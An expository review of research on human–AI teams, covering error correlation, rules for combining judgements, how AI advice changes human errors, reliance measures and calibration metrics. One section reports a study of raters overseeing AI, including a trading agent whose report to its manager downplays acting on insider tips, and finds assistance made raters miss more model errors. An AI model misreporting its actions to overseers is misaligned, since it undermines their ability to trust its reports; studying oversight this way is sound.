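Complementarity in this sense requires the mixed pair to have the largest of the three values. If ability is one divided by the standard deviation of the errors, the expression for the mixed pair equals one divided by the lowest error variance for two estimates. A higher correlation therefore lowers the mixed pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the lower ability to the higher.

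To test this, the researchers distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories at four levels each to make 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, at least six per image, and ran five networks on the same images. For lightly distorted images, the latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairs of one person and one network were more accurate than the other pairs, especially on heavily distorted images. The exception was AlexNet, a weak network, which did not always improve a person's accuracy more than a second person did.

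The condition explains why AlexNet could fail despite making different errors. For their theoretical prediction, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of networks. With these values, a network weaker than the person needs at least 79% of the person's ability for the mixed pair to win, and a person weaker than the network needs at least 72% of the network's. If the errors of people and networks were unrelated, these minimums would fall to about 48% and 41%. A lower correlation therefore allows weaker partners to help, but a partner can still be too weak.

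Confidence also contributed to the result. On the most distorted images, human–network pairs were right 74.8% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 73.8% without the person's confidence, 70.1% without the network's, and 67.4% without either. The network's confidence mattered more, probably because it covered all 16 labels, while the person rated their confidence only in the label they chose.

A computer combined the answers in this experiment and participants never saw the network's output, so the results show what a team could have gained rather than how people would have used the advice. The networks are also old. Athreya and Malladi found that a few recent vision models err as consistently with people as people do with one another, which suggests that the gap between 0.4 and 0.7 may be smaller for today's best systems.

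### Adding a person to language models

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler rule on a task where language models already outperformed experts. Each case paired a published neuroscience abstract with a version whose results had been altered, and the task was to identify the original. The data contain 503 answers from 171 neuroscience experts on 100 cases. The models were three sizes of Llama 2. Each chose the version whose text it predicted better, and its confidence was the size of the difference in predictability between the two versions.

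The rule is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two options is correct. Each team member contributes one number, whose sign shows the chosen option and whose size shows their confidence. The regression learns a weight for each member from past cases, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the team's answer. To test the rule, the researchers left out one case at a time, learned the weights from the other 99 and predicted the answer to the omitted case.

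Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three language models, although people alone were less accurate than any of the models. A person and a model also did better than two models. When the researchers used only the members' choices and ignored their confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one.

For a team of two, this loss is unavoidable. With two options, a rule that uses only the answers must choose one member's answer whenever they disagree. If neither member is more reliable on one option than on the other, the rule can do no better than always choosing the more accurate member's answer. Low error correlation creates cases that a team could correct, but the team also needs some sign of who is right. In the noisy-image data from 2022, by contrast, removing confidence from this regression did not harm mixed teams. There were 16 labels, and the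 networks' confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The comparison between a second model and a person favours the person, because all three models belong to one family and similar cases were difficult for them. Yáñez and colleagues also deliberately chose models and test cases with a small performance gap between people and models, and they warn that a person may have nothing to add to a vastly better model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result does not establish that an expert would improve a current model on this task. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports a similar advantage on more than 2,000 written medical cases, where mixed groups of physicians and language models beat groups of only physicians or only models.

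Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation reflects outcomes that surprised every forecaster, as the previous section explains.

Newer models still differ in how much they add to a team. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. The best team took two forecasts from a specially trained open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores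 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two made similar forecasts and could replace each other. The comparison used only 113 questions and had no confidence intervals, so the order of these contributions is more reliable than their size.

### When the person does not know how good the model is

The calculations so far assume that the team has data on how accurate the model is and how its errors relate to the person's. A scientist who asks a new model to predict the results of experiments may have no such data. Collecting the model's forecasts is easy, but checking them requires running the experiments. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder ask what this scientist must assume to guarantee that using the model will help. Help is guaranteed if some rule for using the model's forecasts does at least as well as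 the scientist's own forecast in every situation the scientist considers possible, and better in at least one.

In their main model, the person knows how reliable their own forecasts are and how closely the model's forecasts follow them, but not how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the model's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible. Let γ be the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the model's. A rule that gives the model's forecast a positive weight can guarantee a benefit if and only if

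γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is due to error)

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the condition becomes harder to meet as the person becomes more skilled. For example, if δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.3 when error accounts for 60% of the variance in the person's forecasts, and below 0.1 when it accounts for 20%. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since the guarantee is easiest to get when the person is weak and the model is strong.

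The guaranteed gain can also be very small. It is at most the square of the difference between the two sides of the condition, divided by the variance of the model's forecasts. If the truth and the model's forecasts each have a variance of 1, the skilled person whose limit is 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.20 when working alone. The guaranteed reduction in that error is 0.01 if γ is zero and 0.0025 if γ is 0.05.

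No such threshold applies when the person knows how all the quantities are related. The model then helps whenever its forecast contains useful information that the person's lacks, even if the best weight on the model's forecast is negative. A person who is uncertain about these relationships may not know whether the weight should be positive or negative. If they don't, moving towards the model's forecast helps in some of the situations they consider possible and hurts in others, so no move is safe in all of them.

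In the real forecasts that Byun and Wilder examined, the error correlation was 0.963 between experts and GPT-5 on 181 ForecastBench questions, and 0.216 between people and GPT-5-mini on 43 TESS experiments.

The ForecastBench figure deserves little weight. The experts' forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Spiro reports 0.084 for the community forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. GPT-5's error fell to 0.216 when the prompt told it to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. These results suggest that the data may record some forecasts or outcomes the wrong way round, which would give people and models large errors in the same direction. The TESS figure shows no such sign of a data problem.

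Of the 12 attempts to lower the error correlation by changing the prompt, only the contrarian prompt on TESS made it negative (−0.338). Other prompts were instructions to predict the human error and adjust in the opposite direction, to follow a different line of reasoning, or to ignore background information. On ForecastBench, asking the model to correct the human error raised the correlation to 0.995.

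The one success shows that a less accurate model can be a more useful partner. The contrarian prompt raised GPT-5-mini's own squared error on TESS from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining its forecasts with people's gave an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for people's recalibrated forecasts alone. The improvement over people alone is about 6%, based on only 43 experiments.

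Error correlation measured on one topic may not hold on another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the person and the model on all topics but one, then tested them on the topic left out. For TESS experiments on agenda setting, these weights did as well as weights fitted on that topic. For immigration attitudes, their squared error was about six times that of weights fitted on the topic itself (0.00294 against 0.00047).

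### Why no single critical correlation applies everywhere

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a critical correlation for two-option decisions. They claim that above it, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can achieve complementarity, where the team outperforms its better member. If both members have accuracy *a*, their formula for the critical value simplifies to *a*²/(1 − *a*).

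The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 at chance accuracy (50%) and 3.2 at 80%. The threshold passes 1, the highest possible correlation, at an accuracy of about 62%. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only near chance and that elsewhere the threshold also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yet their plain-language explanation gives a threshold of 0.8 for two members who are each 80% accurate. They also say that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, but if the threshold equaled accuracy, it would rise as accuracy rose and make complementarity easier.

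Confidence matters because it can help a team choose between the reader and the model when they disagree. In the invented example of 1,000 scans, they disagree on 170, and the model is right on 110 of these. A rule for choosing between them beats the model alone only if it picks the right answer on more than 110 of the 170 (65%). If their errors overlapped more, they would disagree on fewer scans and the model would be right on a larger share of them, so the rule would have to be more accurate. The correlation at which the team stops gaining therefore depends on how accurate the rule is.

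| Share of disputed scans on which the rule picks the right answer | Phi at which the team stops beating the model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.80 |

These limits apply only to accuracies of 80% and 85%. If the reader and the model were equally accurate, any rule that was right on more than half of the disputed scans would improve on either alone at every correlation below 1, though only slightly when the correlation was high. The limit also depends on how their answers are combined. For the tumour volumes, combining the same reader's and model's estimates stops helping at a correlation of 0.575 with a simple average and at 0.8 with the best weights.

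Guo and colleagues tested their threshold on 4,000 pairs of people and networks from the 2022 image data. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not significantly different from zero. This supports the expectation that higher correlations go with smaller gains, but it does not establish a point beyond which gains are impossible, because an average near zero can include pairs that gain and pairs that lose.

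Their claim also covers only rules that combine answers the members have already given. A reader who discusses a scan with a model may reach a diagnosis that neither gave at first, however correlated their separate answers were.

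## How seeing the model's answer changes human errors

The calculations so far used answers that the person and the model gave separately. In the most common kind of team, the person sees the model's answer before deciding, which can change how many errors the person makes and in which cases.

### Accuracy on the model's errors

Researchers track this change by using the joint outcomes table to calculate the person's accuracy separately for cases the model gets wrong and cases it gets right.

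Shi and colleagues compare both figures with and without assistance. They keep the model's answers fixed because a change in the model could otherwise look like a change in the person.

The hypothetical reader got 830 of the 1,000 scans right with the model's advice. Suppose a new display that also shows the model's reasons raises this to 840. Accuracy is then 84%, compared with 80% unaided.

| | Unaided | With the new display |
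|---|---|---|
| Reader right, all 1,000 scans | 800 (80%) | 840 (84%) |
| Reader right, 850 scans the model gets right | 740 (87%) | 810 (95%) |
| Reader right, 150 scans the model gets wrong | 60 (40%) | 30 (20%) |
| Both wrong | 90 | 120 |
| Opportunity | 6% | 3% |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.73 |

After seeing the model's answers, the reader gets 70 more scans right where the model is right and 30 fewer where it is wrong. The reader's overall accuracy rises, even though they catch half as many of the model's errors. A perfect chooser between the reader's answers and the model's would get 880 scans right using the reader's aided answers and 910 using the unaided ones.

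Some loss of this kind is normal for anyone who uses advice, because even good advice is sometimes wrong. A reader who copied every answer would catch none of the model's errors and still score 85%, one point more than this reader. If the reader's decision is final and all errors are equally bad, overall accuracy is enough to choose between two displays. Accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong matters more when the person's job is to catch the model's mistakes, or when a later step chooses between the person's answer and the model's.

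### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

If people give a first answer before seeing the advice, a study can also count how often they change it for better or worse. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Relative AI reliance is the share of final answers that are right when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of final answers that are right when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

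Suppose the reader changed answers only on the 170 scans where the model disagreed. The reader was wrong at first and the model right on 110 of these, and the reader ended up right on 70 of them, so relative AI reliance is 64%. On the other 60, the reader kept the right answer 30 times, so relative self-reliance is 50%. The two measures then link the unaided and aided accuracies:

aided accuracy on the model's errors = unaided accuracy on them × relative self-reliance

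aided accuracy on the model's correct answers = unaided accuracy on them + (1 − unaided accuracy on them) × relative AI reliance

For the scans, the first line gives 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.64 = 0.95. Both formulas assume that people keep every answer the model agrees with. This is reasonable with two options, but less so for open questions, where advice can lead a person to an answer that neither the person nor the model gave at first.

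Neither measure alone shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the model on a random 60% of disputed scans would have a relative AI reliance of 60% and a relative self-reliance of 40%. Random following at any rate gives a sum of 100%, so only a higher sum is evidence of that ability. The reader's sum is 114%, a little better than chance. To beat the model alone while still missing 40 of the 110 corrections, the reader would have to keep more than 40 of the 60 right answers, a relative self-reliance above 67%.

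In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with explanations based only on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are confidence intervals, so the direction of each effect is more certain than its size.

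A single score for appropriate reliance can hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help participants distinguish right advice from wrong.

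Schemmer and colleagues' measures require each person to answer before seeing the model's advice, whereas a study can compare conditional accuracies between different people. Asking for this first answer may change how people use the advice. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for it as a possible way to preserve human corrections, but they did not test this.

### Two kinds of assistance on 3,957 questions

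The same researchers ran the largest test of the conditional accuracies. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets that resemble overseeing AI. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%, so there were plenty of model errors to catch. The results may therefore not apply to work where the model is nearly always right.

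The 416 participants, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Each question received three unaided judgements and three with each kind of assistance. The most common answer in each set of three became the committee's answer.

One kind of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer. The other kind divided the question into subtasks. Gemini 3 Flash filled in the answers it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and then assembled a response for the rater to review.

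| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Committee accuracy, aided | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On the model's errors, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| On the model's errors, aided | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on the model's correct answers | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but committees with assistance caught far fewer of the model's errors. These figures imply that the correlation (phi) between committee and model errors rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 with candidate answers, and from about 0.41 to 0.68 with subtasks. With assistance, the committees' errors correlated with the model's about as strongly as the two models' errors did with each other (phi = 0.60).

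The study does not establish that assistance caused this. The researchers collected data for each condition in a separate online study, and their records do not show that they assigned participants at random, so the raters in one condition may have been more skilled or careful than those in another. Some groups were also small. All the unaided judgements on the robot tasks came from just 11 people. On these tasks, committees recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans unaided, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

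Under both kinds of assistance, accuracy fell on questions the model got wrong and rose on questions it got right. A difference in skill alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a weaker group should do worse on both sets of questions. Each kind of assistance used a different model, so the design cannot show which kind of assistance was worse.

The averages also combine very different results. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps because the assistant could not search the web. When scoring that dataset, the researchers compared raters' answers with those from a version of the model that could search, so raters had not always seen the model answer used in the comparison.

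### How the assistance misled raters

Offering raters alternatives did little to protect them from the model's errors. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about preferred replies. Raters couldn't see the ranking, so the rationales or the raters' own leanings must have led them to the wrong answers.

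One deception question concerned a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips. Its report to the manager mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. The reference answer was "not deceptive", because the report disclosed the role of the tips, and all three unaided raters chose it. The assistant's case for "deceptive" was that the report tried to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three raters who saw the candidate answers chose "deceptive", although none reported more than 50% confidence.

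The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none for the rater in 86.5% of sessions. Raters mostly reviewed what the model had written.

Assistance can also lead people to make errors that the model does not. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini's answer was right, but the three raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

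### Choosing between the answers afterwards

A router might still recover some of the people's corrections by choosing between their answers and the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a source of people's answers, a model, a confidence signal and a way of rescaling that signal. For each configuration they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result in favor of routing. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the people's answers alone or the model's alone, whichever was better.

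Results were slightly better when the researchers pooled all 3,163 test questions. The best rule for choosing between unaided committees and Sonnet beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points, whereas a perfect rule would have beaten it by about 12. Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to achieve the rest of that gain. One rule for Gemini selected Gemini's answer on every question, so it missed all 418 corrections that unaided committees could have made.

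Routing did not undo the effects of assistance either. On questions the model got wrong, routed answers were 7.2 points less accurate when the individual raters had seen candidate answers than when they had worked unaided. For subtasks the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance. A hospital or laboratory that plans to choose between human and model answers therefore has a reason to collect the human answers before showing any advice.

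### Showing evidence without a verdict

People may rely more on their own judgement if the AI gives them material to assess rather than a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having raters mark 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini answers as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web scored 87.7%, while individual raters scored 75.1%.

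The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. They sent people only the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or less. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%, so using the human votes for them raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

To test whether assistance could improve on this, the researchers divided raters into ten separate groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, unaided raters scored 71.3%. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, scored 79.3%. Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86%.

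The order changed on sentences where the verdict was wrong, with raters who saw only the evidence scoring 64.0% and unaided raters 61.5%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters. Over all 280 sentences, evidence alone was the only form of assistance that significantly raised accuracy. Majority votes from raters with evidence were 91.3% accurate on the whole set.

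This result is more encouraging than that of Shi and colleagues, whose candidate answers each came with an argument for a conclusion. However, the fact-checker was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so the experiment could have missed a modest harm from showing evidence. The fact-checker was also unsure about all 280, so the results do not show whether evidence would help people notice confident errors, which this system never sends to a person.

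The advantage also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered it. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting assistance as raters become more skilled.

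### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can mislead even a person who knows how accurate the model is. If the person and the model relied on the same evidence, the model's agreement adds little, but the person may take it for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, shows when this mistake, called correlation neglect, makes advice harmful.

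The framework treats evidence as a pool of cues, each a noisy indication of some true quantity. The person and the model each have some of the cues, and the overlap *λ* is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so it grows with the number of cues. Let *p* be the precision of prior knowledge, *h* the precision of the person's cues and *a* the precision of the model's cues.

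A person who neglects correlation weights the two estimates by their precision, as if they had no cues in common. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the result is

expected squared error = 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

The first term would be the whole error if the cues were separate, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The person alone has an expected squared error of 1/(*p* + *h*), and the model alone has 1/(*p* + *a*).

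Suppose a reader estimates the size of a tumour from ten cues. The model has five cues, four of which the reader already has, so the overlap is 0.8. Each cue has a precision of 1, and so does the prior knowledge. Without the model's advice, the reader's expected squared error is 1/11, or 0.091. With the advice, *T* is 16 and the error is 1/16 + 2 × 0.8 × 5/256 = 0.094. The advice adds one new cue but raises the error by about 3%, because the reader counts the other four cues twice.

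If the reader had allowed for the overlap, the error would have fallen to 0.089. Correlation neglect also makes the reader overconfident. A reader who believed all the cues were separate would expect an error of only 1/16, or 0.063.

Advice harms such a person only if the overlap is above one half and

*a* < (*p* + *h*)(2*λ* − 1)

In the example, the model needs the equivalent of more than 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 cues for its advice to help. If the model has ten cues and shares eight of them with the reader, the aided reader's error would be 0.084, lower than the 0.091 each would have alone. At the same overlap, a model with more than about 11.3 cues would do better alone than the aided reader. If the overlap were above about 0.95, the aided reader would never beat both the reader alone and the model alone.

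The researchers conclude that, as models improve, automation eventually outperforms a person who neglects correlation. This assumes that people never learn to account for the correlation. Someone who weighted the evidence correctly would never do worse after seeing the advice than without it.

The formula also implies that double counting can raise the person's squared error by at most one eighth, whatever the values of *p*, *h*, *a* and *λ*. Larger increases from advice must have another cause, such as trusting a model more than its accuracy justifies.

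### How much weight people give the model

An experiment with radiologists suggests that correlation neglect can occur alongside too little trust. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

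*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to decisions with two options and added a measure of trust. Trust is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, divided by the weight that correct reasoning would give it under the person's beliefs about overlap. In this version, a weak AI can harm a person who ignores correlation only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. This threshold is 50% with full trust and rises as trust falls, so some distrust can protect people from double counting, but it also leads them to make less use of a good model.

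To estimate trust, the researchers used ChatBench, an existing dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered first, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Assistance raised their accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, a much larger gain than in the study by Shi and colleagues, where people and models were about equally accurate.

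Estimated trust was 0.285, so participants gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Participants with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Those with Llama scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% for Llama alone. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The theory predicts no harm from double counting at these levels, so the experiment did not test its central warning about that harm. The data ruled out the possibility that participants ignored correlation completely, but could not show how well they allowed for it.

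Kong and colleagues then estimated how much better-calibrated trust could raise team accuracy. Whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, they simulated replacing the participant's final choice with the answer more likely to be right, given the participant's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while participants did so in 70%. The rule raised team accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

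The 2.6-point gain was simulated on old data, and no participant received training or a new interface. The rule also used the AI's measured success rate on each question over as many as 50 attempts, which people can't calculate in practice because they don't know the right answer. Even with this information, the team remained slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

For Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues explain that participants could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. With a weaker model, reading the answer helped accuracy more than a better general level of trust did.

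## Measuring the calibration of a team's confidence

A doctor who hears that a reader is 95% sure of a diagnosis may skip a second test they would have ordered at 80%. Skipping it is reasonable only if the reader's confidence is well calibrated.

### Whose confidence, and in what

Researchers who study human–AI teams use the word "confidence" for several things. A model's confidence in its answer is usually the probability it assigns to that answer. Most papers call a person's confidence in the model "trust". The word can also refer to the person's confidence in the decision they reach after seeing the model's answer.

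To measure a team's calibration, researchers need to ask how confident the person is in the final decision, because whoever acts on the decision will rely on that figure. Measuring the person and the model separately is not enough, since a team can be miscalibrated even when both are calibrated. To find out whether assistance changed calibration, researchers also need the person's confidence in their unaided answers.

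Papers about trust use the word "calibration" differently. Kong and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean adjusting how far a person relies on the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tracks how often people agree with the AI's correct predictions and how often they recover from its wrong ones. Neither approach tests whether people know how likely their final answers are to be right, and someone could rely on the AI sensibly but still be far too sure of the result.

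*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recorded each kind of confidence separately. Its 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants answered and stated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and then gave a final answer and stated their confidence again.

Over 40 joint cases, participants' confidence in their own first answers moved towards the AI's average confidence of 80%. It stayed closer to that level when they later worked alone, although telling participants whether each answer was right weakened the effect. The AI was right on 80% of the joint cases, so its confidence was well calibrated. Participants were right on only about 64% of cases without its help, so anyone who was 80% confident in their own answers would have been overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

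### Calibration error and calibration gain

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The researcher groups answers by their stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The error is the average size of this difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

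Suppose the reader in the invented example states a confidence with every diagnosis. Unaided, the reader is 90% confident on 500 scans and gets 425 right (85%). On the other 500, the reader is 80% confident and gets 375 right (75%). The reader is 5 percentage points too confident in both groups, so the calibration error is 5 points.

With the display that shows the model's reasons, the reader gets 840 scans right instead of 800. The reader now reports 95% confidence on 700 scans and gets 609 right (87%), and reports 80% confidence on 300 and gets 231 right (77%). The calibration error is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 points.

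Calibration gain is the calibration error of the unaided judgements minus that of the team's final judgements, here 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 points. It appears to have no standard formula. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, use the phrase for a fall in calibration error but do not define it. Researchers who report a calibration gain should therefore state the formula and how they grouped the answers.

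The reader is overconfident in every group, both with and without assistance, so the calibration gain equals the rise in accuracy minus the rise in average confidence. Accuracy rose by 4 points, but average confidence rose by 5.5, from 85% to 90.5%. The display therefore made the reader more accurate but also more overconfident, with a calibration gain of −1.5 points.

A gain of −1.5 points on 1,000 scans could be due to chance, so it would not establish that calibration got worse. The display corrected 70 of the reader's wrong answers and made 30 correct ones wrong, so the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point.

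### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures how far each stated confidence was from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Someone who is always completely certain scores 0 if every answer is right and 1 if every answer is wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so it is suitable for setting participants' pay. Hegeman and colleagues used it to set each participant's chance of winning a $4 bonus.

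The score can be split into three parts. Suppose that when a person states a confidence of *p*, they are right with frequency *q*. The average squared error of those answers is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The term (*p* − *q*)² is the cost of stating *p* instead of *q*, and the rest would remain even if the person had stated *q*. Averaging over all answers, with *a* for overall accuracy, gives

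Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = average of (*p* − *q*)²

resolution = average of (*q* − *a*)²

uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)

The name "reliability" is confusing because a higher value means worse calibration. Resolution is higher, and therefore better, when accuracy differs more between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

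| | Unaided | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 5 points | 6.5 points |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.137 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.134 |

The Brier score improved by 0.023 even though reliability and resolution both got worse. All of the improvement came from the uncertainty term, which fell because the reader made fewer errors. Reporting only the Brier score could give the impression that the display had improved the reader's confidence ratings.

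How the Brier score splits into its components depends on what the person was asked to state. Hegeman and colleagues asked for the probability that a cell was of a certain type, rather than for confidence in an answer. With two options, the total score is the same either way. But when people state the probability of a cell type, the uncertainty term depends on how common that type is, so it stays the same when accuracy improves. The benefit of better answers appears in the resolution term instead.

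Calibration error can also depend on whether it is measured from a reader's confidence in their answers or from their probabilities of disease. Suppose a reader is right 90% of the time when they say "80% sure it's disease" and 70% of the time when they say "80% sure it's healthy". If both statements are equally common, the reader is right 80% of the time overall, so their confidence looks perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities of disease are 10 points too low in both cases (80% instead of 90%, and 20% instead of 30%).

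### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. To measure it, a researcher chooses a confidence threshold and calculates the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers given with confidence above it. Plotting these two shares against each other for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

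The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, warn that machine-learning papers usually report a different AUC. That AUC measures how well a score separates the categories themselves, such as diseased and healthy scans.

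For the reader in the example, the AUC is 0.578 both with and without the display, so discrimination was poor and did not change. Resolution fell from 0.0025 to 0.0021 because the reader put fewer scans in the less confident group when using the display. In both conditions, they were 10 points more accurate on the scans they were surer about. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, which also fell. Resolution was 1.6% of uncertainty in both conditions, so its drop is not evidence that the reader became worse at recognising their own errors.

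Li and Steyvers point out that researchers can often correct calibration afterwards but cannot easily correct discrimination. If the aided reader is right 87% of the time when 95% confident and 77% of the time when 80% confident, a hospital could substitute the lower figures. That would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.132, but the AUC would stay at 0.578. The hospital would need to derive the correction from one set of scans and test it on another, because a correction always looks perfect on the scans used to derive it.

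Discrimination can also matter more than accuracy when choosing a teammate. Li and Steyvers paired people with image-recognition networks and used a rule that followed whichever member was more likely to be right, given each one's confidence. In some cases, a less accurate partner with better discrimination improved the pair's accuracy more than a more accurate partner whose confidence was less informative.

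### Perfect calibration without information

A forecaster who always states the average frequency is perfectly calibrated. For example, a reader with 80% accuracy who reports 80% confidence on every scan has a calibration error of zero. But because that confidence never varies, it doesn't show which diagnoses need checking, and the reader has a resolution of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

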